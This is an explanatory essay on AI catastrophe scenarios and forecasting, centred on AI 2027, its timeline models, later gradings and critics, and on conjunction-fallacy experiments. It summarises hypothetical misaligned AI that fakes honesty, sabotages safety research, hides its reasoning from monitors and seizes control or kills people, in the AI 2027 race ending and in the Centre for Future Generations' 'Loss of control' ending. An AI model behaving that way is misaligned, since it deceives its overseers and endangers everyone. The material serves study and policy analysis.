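# How narrative scenarios shape forecasts and policy thinking about AI catastrophe

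## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

An AI catastrophe scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to mass deaths, the collapse of institutions, human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over events. Researchers, think tanks, governments and novelists all write them. No such disaster has happened, so nobody can use past cases to estimate how often one will occur, as an insurer does for house fires. Many authors instead tell a story with dates, companies, officials and a chain of decisions. Some present their story as the most likely future, others as a test case for a policy or a plan they would like governments to adopt. It is often hard to tell from a single page which of these a story is meant to be.

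Two terms come up in nearly all AI catastrophe scenarios. A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing out their goals line by line, so a system may learn to behave well in tests while pursuing a different goal. *Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. In most catastrophe stories, people can no longer check or correct what the system does after superintelligence arrives. A system can be misaligned without being very capable, and a superintelligent system can do exactly what its developers wanted.

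### One event, written four ways

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a leading AI model, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

A *forecast* of this event might read: "There is a 10% chance that, before the end of 2029, a government publicly blames a foreign state for such a theft." (The figure is invented.) Readers can check this claim against what happens. The outcome of one 10% forecast says little about the forecaster's skill, but about ten of every hundred such forecasts by a good forecaster should come true.

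A *scenario* describes one possible course of events and need not assign it a probability. For example, a foreign state steals an AI company's model weights, the company's home government puts soldiers in its data centres, and rival governments mistake this for preparation for war. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* similarly defines a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to some situation.

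A *narrative scenario* is a scenario told as a story, with people who make decisions, for example: "In March 2029 an engineer on the night shift notices a server sending out far more data than it should. Her manager, two weeks from a product launch, decides to wait until Monday."

A *scenario forecast* can use exactly the same words about the engineer and her manager, but its authors state in the preface that this is their best guess of what will happen. That claim changes what counts as failure. If 2029 passes without a theft, the scenario forecast was at least partly wrong. A story written only to test a company's security plan has not failed, provided the plan improved.

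Writers mix up the forms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the best-known scenario forecast about AI, described an early case to the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025). The think tank AI Impacts had asked people to describe what they thought the future would be like. Some wrote timelines of dated events starting in the present, while others invented a character and wrote about a day in her life in 2035.

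### Possible, plausible and probable

A future is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is plausible if someone can describe a route to it that informed readers accept at each step. It is probable only if it has a large share of the total probability, which depends on how likely all the alternatives are, and a description of one route leaves those out. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of futures for British policymakers, separates these three categories and adds a fourth, the preferred future. The office says its own five scenarios are plausible, but estimating their likelihood is outside the project's scope.

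Readers can easily mistake a plausible scenario for a probable one, especially when the story is good. Kokotajlo told Sun that his team's exact story was extremely unlikely to come true, since each claim added to a story can only lower the probability of the whole.

Dates cause a separate confusion. The *modal year* for an event is the single most likely year. The *median year* is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. For many technologies the two differ, because an invention cannot arrive earlier than today but can be late by decades. Here is an invented forecast, made in 2025, for the arrival of some AI system:

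| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 11% | 51% |
| 2030 | 9% | 60% |
| 2031 | 7% | 67% |
| 2032–2040 | 18% (2% a year) | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027, at 18%. The median is 2029, the year the cumulative probability first passes 50%. A forecaster with these beliefs might set a story in 2027 because it is the most likely year, while still thinking there is a 74% chance that the system won't exist by the end of that year.

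The year in the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was the modal year, meaning the single most likely one, rather than a median. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, when the story came out Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can) was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Scott Alexander's blog, says the team kept 2027 partly because it would have been annoying to change. Several newspapers later compared that modal year with newer medians and reported the whole gap as a change of mind. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030, a move of two to three years from his old median that looks like nearly four when measured from the year in the title.

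### From nuclear war to oil to AI

SRI's *Scenario planning*, a short history from an institute that helped formalise the method, repeats the common view that it began with Herman Kahn at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American military. Kahn studied nuclear war and, like AI forecasters now, had no past cases to count, because nuclear powers had never fought each other. INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* traces his public reputation to *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). By 1962, when he published *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, he had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute. According to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*, he did not think anyone could predict the future, but he thought people could plan for it better.

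RAND kept up the practice. In *How Nuclear War Might Start*, Digby, Millot and Schwabe (1988) wrote scenarios for a range of conflicts in the early twenty-first century because a Pentagon office wanted more variety in its war games. They hoped that officials who had thought hard about using nuclear weapons would be better at avoiding their use.

Pierre Wack brought the method into business. At Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s, his team wrote contrasting futures for the oil market, including one in which the exporting countries forced prices up sharply, as they did in October 1973. Wack described the work in two 1985 articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, where he argued that the hard part was changing how managers pictured the world. Shell's success made the method famous, but it is weak evidence that the method works, because it is a single case that people remember because it succeeded.

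Writers on AI have drawn on both traditions. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their project to the American military's war games about Taiwan. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, lists Shell's energy scenarios among its models, along with a RAND study, climate scientists' socio-economic pathways, and Kokotajlo's 2021 story about AI.

### The kinds in use

*AI 2027* is the standard example of a *scenario forecast*. It describes itself as a best guess and states that its goal is predictive accuracy. Two arguments for the form are that readers can check it later and that writing it is instructive. When Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 story year by year, he had to work out what chatbots would say about their feelings once millions of people were asking. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull answers and that customers would then demand more personality. He told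 Sun he would not have thought of this otherwise.

Experts, however, have a poor record of prediction. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a review of tools for thinking about the future of AI, rates expert studies highly for their arguments and badly for their predictions. He blames bias, partial perspectives, changes in trends, hidden feedback, and a lack of chances to calibrate. Surveys of many experts cancel out some individual biases, but they record what people believe without the reasons, and all the respondents may be wrong in the same way. Avin's text is several years older than the anthology that contains it and has no entry for a work like *AI 2027*, which combines expert study, trend extrapolation, role-play and storytelling, and probably shares some of the faults of each.

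An *exploratory set* describes several possible futures. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, presents five: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The web edition, *The future of AI*, sorts them by whether AI research by AI systems brings fast or gradual progress and by whether one actor or many control the leading systems. Each scenario has two endings. Plateau can end in a "bright winter" of cheap and useful tools, or in a wave of cyberattacks after a research collective removes the safeguards from a freely available model. Take-off can end in abundance or in "Loss of control", where misaligned systems behave impeccably until 2032, then kill or extort political leaders and build a joint successor to serve their conflicting goals.

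The Centre for Future Generations has published the method it used to build its scenarios. The team listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept the nine that depended least on one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. Nine questions allow 512 combinations. The team removed those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised the draft scenarios using comments from about 20 outside experts.

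The team considered giving each scenario a likelihood but chose not to, because they wanted policymakers to take every path seriously. The way they selected scenarios would also make likelihoods hard to infer from the set. They left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, and they explain that they did so because misuse matters more to policy, not because its absence is unlikely. The fact that "loss of control" is one of ten endings therefore doesn't imply that it has a 10% chance of happening.

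The Government Office for Science defends leaving probabilities out of scenarios, arguing that calculating them does not resolve what is unknown under deep uncertainty. That is a fair point, but a ministry has a limited budget, and when it spends more on preparing for one future than another, it implicitly gives that future more weight.

Exploratory sets are also less independent of scenario forecasts than they appear. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the Centre for Future Generations' outside experts, and the team took its usual ceiling for computing power from *AI 2027*. Where the two works agree, their agreement therefore doesn't count as two separate confirmations. Avin lists groupthink among the risks of such group studies, but he also says they offer a broader view than any single discipline can and bring researchers and policymakers into contact.

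A *prescriptive scenario* describes what its authors think should happen. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents its "Plan A" as a recommendation and only the effects that follow from it as predictions.

In *role-played exercises*, several people create the story instead of a single author. Players take the parts of presidents, company heads or rival states and respond to each other turn by turn, so the plot depends on the choices of people who are trying to win. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 of these exercises. In one game, as Kokotajlo told Sun, players asked their advanced AI systems to build a reliable lie detector. Two governments could then verify a treaty by questioning each other's leaders every day, and a president could test his own staff for loyalty, which set off a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had not thought of any of this.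 Avin considers realistic role-play the most neglected of the tools, and his survey led to the development of a game called Intelligence Rising. He warns that the results depend heavily on the players' expertise and on the facilitator, and that gaps in the players' knowledge can derail a session.

*Fiction* is by far the most plentiful kind, from *Metropolis* to the *Terminator* films. Avin values its freedom of imagination and its relative openness to anyone who wants to write. He gives four reasons for caution:

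- Authors have to entertain, and what entertains need not be a useful guide.
- Films and books favour robots and androids over algorithms and networks, which are harder to picture.
- A few popular works take most of the attention, and many groups of people hardly appear as authors or characters.
- Nobody holds a novelist to account for a misleading picture of the future.

Kokotajlo goes further and calls most fiction dangerous to learn from, because its writers aren't trying to represent reality correctly. But fiction and forecasts are less distinct than that suggests. He also told Sun that his team had Alexander rewrite *AI 2027* several times to make it more entertaining, while the events stayed the team's best guess.

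## How was AI 2027 written, and how has it fared against events?

*AI 2027* is the best scenario forecast to examine closely, because its authors have explained how they wrote it and have twice graded it in public. They published it on 3 April 2025, so readers can now compare about a year and a half of the story, which runs to 2030, with what happened.

### Writing it

Work on AI 2027 began in early 2024. Lifland told Daniel Filan in episode 50 of the AI risk podcast *AXRP* (2026) that he wrote the first draft with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on computing power and security.

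Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with events up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They say they weren't aiming at any particular ending. In the first ending they finished, nearly everybody dies. They wrote a hopeful branch afterwards, from roughly the same starting point, and it took several attempts.

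The hardest part to write was 2027, when AI systems take over AI research. Kokotajlo said in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that the team stopped writing at that point and played war games to see what might come next. They considered turning one game into the story, but instead wrote their own and borrowed from the games. At the end of December 2024 they sent out a draft, and more than 100 people commented, including think-tank researchers and congressional staff. Alexander rewrote the text over the next few months while the others worked through the comments.

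The website also carries five supplements: forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff (the stretch from fully automated coding to superintelligence), AI goals and security. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turn a cool story into a serious contribution to the debate. That is truer of some than of others. By Lifland's account, the computing forecast came early and was used directly in the story. For the AI's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the most likely one in the plot. But the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. They informed the spacing of some milestones but mostly explain reasoning the team had already done, so the date in the title was not calculated from them.

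### The plot

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and the rest of the field, with DeepCent about six months behind. During 2025 and 2026, OpenBrain's AI systems improve mainly at writing code, and the company uses them to speed up its own research. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a *progress multiplier*. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, which means it makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

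In mid-2026 China's leader starts to nationalise the country's AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2, and the race tightens. Four milestones follow within the year:

| Date in the story | Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | The best human coder's work on AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies |
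| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every intellectual task in AI research |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human |

AI 2027 estimates each gap in two steps. For the gap between March and August, it starts with a guess that people working without AI would need about three and a half years. It then assumes that the AI systems multiply the speed of research by 5 at the beginning of the gap and by 25 at the end. At a constant 5, those 42 months would shrink to about eight, and at a constant 25 to less than two. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25, the estimate is about four months, close to the five in the story. It depends mostly on the multipliers, which nobody can measure for systems that don't exist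 yet.

By September 2027 OpenBrain has a misaligned AI, Agent-4. Its training rewarded honesty only where graders could check, and elsewhere rewarded the appearance of honesty. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. Someone quits and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

In the "race" ending, which the authors thought more likely, OpenBrain carries on. The AI systems build successors that share their goals, and they spread through business and government because they are useful. Robots build more robots from 2028. The United States and China then agree to run a merged AI system on new chips that can run nothing else, and neither government knows that both original systems were misaligned. By 2030 people still sign off on decisions but have little power over them, and the AI kills almost everyone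 with a biological weapon.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain accepts weaker performance in return for systems it can monitor. Alexander describes the crucial choice as keeping AI systems reasoning in English rather than in "neuralese", streams of numbers that carry more information but people can't read. Older AI systems, too limited to plot anything, can then monitor the reasoning. The American AI turns out aligned and the Chinese one doesn't, and the two countries again make a deal. Humanity survives, but Lifland concedes that this takes luck. OpenBrain has only a few months to test its new methods and can't be confident that they have worked.

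### What writing it taught the authors

Kokotajlo's favourite example is the lie detector from the war games, which made it possible to verify a treaty. Alexander has since pointed out that officials could get round it by lying to their president about a secret programme, so that he took the test without knowing the truth. A lie detector for AI systems would make alignment much easier, but people would have to trust the AI systems that had built it.

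Lifland gives the example of a failed attempt to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months. The team spent some time on it, but every version required governments to act in ways they found implausible, so they gave up and wrote an ending in which OpenBrain gets lucky and solves alignment that quickly. They learned from this how much political room a longer slowdown would need, at least on their own view of politics.

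While writing a private scenario during his time at OpenAI, Kokotajlo also realised that companies a few months behind the leader would have a motive to start calling for safety rules. The idea reappears in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's American competitors push for immediate regulation in July 2027 but are too late.

Alexander, who wrote the final prose of AI 2027, came away from the project expecting AI hacking to frighten governments before AI bioweapons do, partly because there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He also concluded that if events move as fast as in the scenario, a handful of company insiders will decide how safe the systems are. He is therefore tempted to urge safety-conscious people to join AI companies and stay there, though he adds that he hadn't checked this advice with people who know more. He still doubts that superintelligent systems could rebuild industry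 in a year, as they do in the scenario.

These lessons are about what follows from the authors' assumptions. For example, a war game can show that a working lie detector would unsettle a government, but it is not evidence that anyone will build one.

### The story from 2021

Part of the authors' reputation rests on *What 2026 Looks Like*, the blog post that Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He estimates that it took him two months of half-time work. Kokotajlo and colleagues list its successes on the *AI 2027* website, and Alexander added some misses in *Introducing AI 2027*:

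| Claim in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI models reason step by step in text ("chain of thought") | Correct |
| Developers get better answers by spending more computing power on each one | Correct |
| Training runs cost $100 million | Correct |
| The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China in mid-2024 | Correct, but it happened in late 2022 |
| AI beats people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025 | Correct, but it happened in late 2022 |
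| AI-generated propaganda rises | Had not materialised when Alexander wrote in 2025 |

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast has a good record for a five-year forecast about a fast-moving technology. He expected the export controls more than a year later than they came, and the Diplomacy result at least two years later. He was too cautious about both, though *AI 2027* might lead readers to think he always exaggerates such things. His claim about propaganda, which concerned society rather than technology, was wrong.

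Kokotajlo told Sun that dozens of people could have written something as accurate as his post, but that they were busy working at AI companies or on safety research. There is also a selection problem, because people cite this post for its accuracy and nobody has collected the other stories written in 2021 to see how often they were accurate.

### Grading the first year

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published the first full grading of it, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the pace in the story.

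*Pace* is the actual change since the scenario began divided by the change it predicted for the same months. A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, the best score at the start was 72%. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. The score therefore rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, a pace of about 0.2 by this simple calculation, even though 74.5% looks fairly close to 85%.

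AI 2027 has the takeoff begin in January 2027, 21 months after publication. If events move at 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin in December 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even these dates were too early, because they expected companies to run short of new computing power and new staff. With that adjustment, they got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

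The accuracy of individual predictions varies a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, a little above the $18 billion AI 2027 predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, whereas AI 2027 predicted that figure for June. The authors had expected one company to lead its American rivals by three to nine months and now guess that the lead was two months at most. They were broadly right that coding agents would catch on while general-purpose personal assistants struggled to find users.

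The worst score, 17%, is for *uplift*, the speed-up that AI gives to software research. The team wrote AI 2027 before METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, one author explains that the team therefore set the starting level too high. By the end of 2025, they thought uplift had only just reached the level they had assumed for the beginning of that year. One of them told Second Thoughts, a blog that had checked the scores, that the low score mostly reflected the revised starting level rather than slow growth since then.

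Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of their own predictions is weak evidence, even though they publish a spreadsheet and report their own mistakes, because they have many choices about how to score them. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. They averaged by category so that computing wouldn't dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the predictions individually would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On the length of coding tasks, AI systems are progressing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of Lifland and Kokotajlo's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of an incorrectly drawn curve they shared at publication. The verbal predictions require even more judgment to grade. One reader asked under the post how they could grade OpenBrain's lead without saying which real company they thought was ahead.

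A survey of forecasters offers a rough comparison. Respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81%. Their forecast for the leading AI companies' combined revenue was only about half the actual total. *AI 2027* also overestimated the benchmark score, but its revenue forecast was more accurate than theirs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but its author didn't think the overestimates should change the views of forecasters as a group by much.

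### Right about computers, less right about China

In August 2026 the team graded the scenario again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates that events had moved at 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures the team counted and how it averaged them. The team had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so this range and the earlier 65% aren't fully comparable.

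In its verbal grading, the update rates the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", as very accurate. The next section, "China Wakes Up", looks inaccurate because the Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects, but its technical details held up. In the story, the best Chinese models trail by about six months, and a comparison of real models gives about seven. The update still considers the story's figure for China's share of the world's AI computing power, 12%, about right.

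AI 2027 made its largest numerical error in forecasting how much the public would care about AI. The survey chosen to measure this shows no increase, although AI seems much more prominent to the scenario's writers than it did a year earlier, and they wonder whether they chose the wrong survey.

One story can easily do well on technology and badly on politics. Computing power and revenue reflect the work of thousands of engineers and the spending of millions of customers, so they rarely jump, and AI 2027 projected 2025 and 2026 largely by extending straight lines on charts. Nationalising Chinese AI research depends on a decision by a few people, perhaps one, and no trend line shows when they will make it. Kokotajlo was frank with Sun about the difficulty of predicting politics. An earlier draft had California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, becoming law, which didn't happen. The published text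 has JD Vance winning the presidency in 2028 because the team asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and made its best guess.

The difference matters because the plot depends on politics. The committee that votes on whether to slow down would face an easier choice without a close race with China. We can infer little about how it would vote from a score of 80% for chips and revenue.

### The curve behind the date

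The timelines forecast drew heavy criticism, especially from titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. The most disputed part of the forecast's model is a curve. According to Sun, titotal argued that errors in the model had caused *AI 2027* to create a dangerous illusion of certainty.

METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the version of the model that matches the story, the time horizon at 80% reliability starts at 30 minutes and first doubles in four months. Each later doubling takes 15% less time than the one before (3.4 months, then 2.9, then 2.5, and so on). The authors call such growth *superexponential*, meaning faster than any steady rate of doubling.

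A superhuman coder needs a horizon of a little over a year of work. Going from 30 minutes to 2,000 working hours takes about 12 doublings. On this curve, those doublings take 23 months, from spring 2025 to early 2027. If each one took four months, they would take 48 months and the coder would arrive in 2029. The assumption that each doubling is easier than the last therefore brings the date forward by two years.

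The shape of the curve also nearly fixes the answer before any data go in. Its doubling times never add up to more than 4 ÷ 0.15, or just under 27 months, however many there are, so after 27 months the time horizon is infinite. If the starting point were badly wrong, and the AI systems of early 2025 had a time horizon of only seven and a half minutes, the superhuman coder would arrive one month later, compared with eight months later under steady doubling.

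In response, Lifland told AXRP that the full model never relied on this curve alone. It gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, 45% to steady doubling and 10% to something slower. He also defends the curve in principle, arguing that an AI system will at some point beat the best people at tasks of any length, and that its time horizon will then be infinite, which steady doubling can never produce. He adds that somebody who can finish a hundred-year project needs few new skills to finish a five-hundred-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many.

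Those are reasons to think the curve eventually bends upward, but they don't show that it does so by 2027. Lifland calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. At the time, the model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland set his own forecast at 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He now thinks the later date looks better. FutureSearch (2025), a company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. Someone who reads only the story won't learn of these disagreements.

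A new timelines model replaced the old one on December 31, 2025, but its forecast still depends heavily on how much easier or harder each doubling becomes. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the new model. Changing only the one that sets this difficulty can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### How the dates have moved

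The authors' forecasts have moved later and then earlier again. The medians below are for the arrival of an *automated coder* and of AGI, which should come later. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it.

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
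| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

By the end of 2025, both men expected an automated coder later than they had once expected AGI. In the spring they reversed much of that delay. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR had published a revised set of tasks, new models had kept to the fast trend, and Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. He also lowered the horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that lower requirement accounts for about six months of the shift.

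The August 2026 update brought the dates slightly closer again and added a method that readers can check by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the extra speed (the multiplier minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a multiplier of 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Other figures he mentions give different dates. If AI makes programmers only 1.04 times as fast, roughly his lower bound, the date is spring 2030. If it makes them four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey, and the extra speed doubles every three and a half months, the date is mid-2027.

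The update also uses time horizons and company revenue to estimate the date, and Lifland and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that all three methods agree. Kokotajlo counts the pace of *AI 2027* as a fourth sign, since progress at 75% of the story's speed implies an automated coder in mid-2027, and progress at 60% implies early 2028. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and that Lifland saw some results before setting his numbers.

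In August they also changed their forecasts to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. This makes the forecasts clearer, but if governments or companies do slow AI down, nobody will be able to tell whether the dates were right.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again after a new METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He presented this as a disagreement with the project, so its own estimate must be about 50% or higher. He also worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

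Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew the opposite conclusion from that autumn's evidence. He argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in everyday research than METR's benchmark suggests. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks AI could complete at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* projected. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can mark, and real work often lacks both. *AI 2027*'s original forecast acknowledged this gap by setting a different requirement for messy real-world tasks. If Naam is right, though, *AI 2027* could score well for pace on the benchmark while becoming less accurate about the real-world ability the benchmark is meant to represent.

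### Too few surprises

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the story runs unrealistically smoothly, with fewer shocks than real history. Lifland largely accepts this, and his explanation applies to any story built from best guesses. Suppose some wild event has a 3% chance of happening in any month. The best guess for each month is that it won't happen, so a writer who goes month by month leaves it out every time. Yet the chance that it happens at least once in three years is about two in three. With ten such events, it would be very strange for none to occur, but a story written this way includes none of them.

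The remedy would be to draw some shocks at random and write them into the scenario. Lifland thinks the team should probably have done more of this, but he understands why they held back, since any particular shock is unlikely and gives critics something to mock.

### What no event has tested yet

AI 2027 describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as mostly extensions of trends, and its later ones as guesses about the effects of AI systems that do AI research. It says the later part could plausibly go about five times faster or slower than in the story. The gradings so far cover only the forecasts up to the end of 2026, which were easier to make.

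The deaths in the race ending come in 2030, and they depend on claims that revenue and benchmark scores provide little evidence about. An AI system has to acquire its own goals and hide them, the people in charge have to see warning signs and go on anyway, and the rest of the world has to be unable to defend itself. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, disputes the last of these. Kokotajlo calls the exact story extremely unlikely, and Lifland recalls giving the particular goals they chose for the AI a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Lifland thinks the outcome depends much less on such details, because once misaligned systems run everything they could kill people in many ways, but the gradings don't test that argument.

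The next real test of *AI 2027* comes at the end of 2027. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a sceptic who had read the story, gives rival forecasts for that date, including that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. If those forecasts prove right, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about the speed of the takeoff, though its authors could still hold that the same ending will come later.

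## Why does a detailed story seem more likely than it is?

Kokotajlo was applying the *conjunction rule* of probability when he called his team's exact story extremely unlikely. Under this rule, a claim that needs several things to be true can never be more probable than any one of them. For example, every future in which a foreign state steals an AI model's weights and a war follows is also a future in which it steals the weights, so a theft, with or without a war, is at least as probable as a theft followed by a war.

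The chance of a whole story is the chance of its first step multiplied by the chance of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At 90% per step, the chance is about 35%. Each step would need a chance of about 93% for the whole story to be as likely as not.

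| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A reader follows a story one step at a time, in a world where the earlier steps have already happened. If each step is 80% likely given those before it, each seems solid. Nothing prompts her to multiply the probabilities, so she may finish a ten-step story thinking its likelihood is closer to 80% than to 11%.

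### Bank tellers, doctors and professional forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people obey the conjunction rule, that two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone. They used dozens of problems and more than 3,000 participants. In the best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option.

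Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" to "bank teller" makes the description fit her better even though it covers fewer women. When the researchers left out the personality sketch and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone judged her at least as likely to be a bank teller as a feminist bank teller.

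Training did not reliably prevent this error. When the two statements about Linda appeared in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science broke the rule, compared with 89% of undergraduates. In a version that made the comparison obvious, 36% of social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still got it wrong. Knowing the subject didn't reliably prevent it either. The researchers gave 103 hospital doctors short case histories and asked them to rank lists of symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% of their answers ranked a rare symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

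Stories add causes and motives as well as description, and these have a similar effect. In another problem, police are investigating Mr P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling. Some students ranked the possibility that he "killed one of his employees", while others ranked the same possibility with a motive added, that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The version with the motive can't be more likely, because it excludes killings done for any other reason. Yet 50% of the students who read about the motive thought the killing more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who didn't. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't something the reader would have thought of unaided, all of which also make for a good plot.

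The experiments closest to AI scenarios involved forecasts for the following year. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of several events in 1983. One question asked half of them about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and the other half about a Californian earthquake that caused a flood with the same death toll. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood from any cause, anywhere on the continent, and 3.1% for the flood caused by the earthquake.

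That July the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The first group's average was 0.14%. The second group's was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though it required both events to happen. The difference was smaller in a question about oil, where the average estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in American consumption and 0.36% for the same fall together with a rise in prices.

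Tversky and Kahneman think hypothetical causes mislead people because we naturally judge how likely an effect is if the cause occurs. For example, a diplomatic break is quite likely if tanks roll into Poland. A forecaster should then lower that estimate sharply because an invasion is unlikely, but the first estimate still influences her and she lowers it too little.

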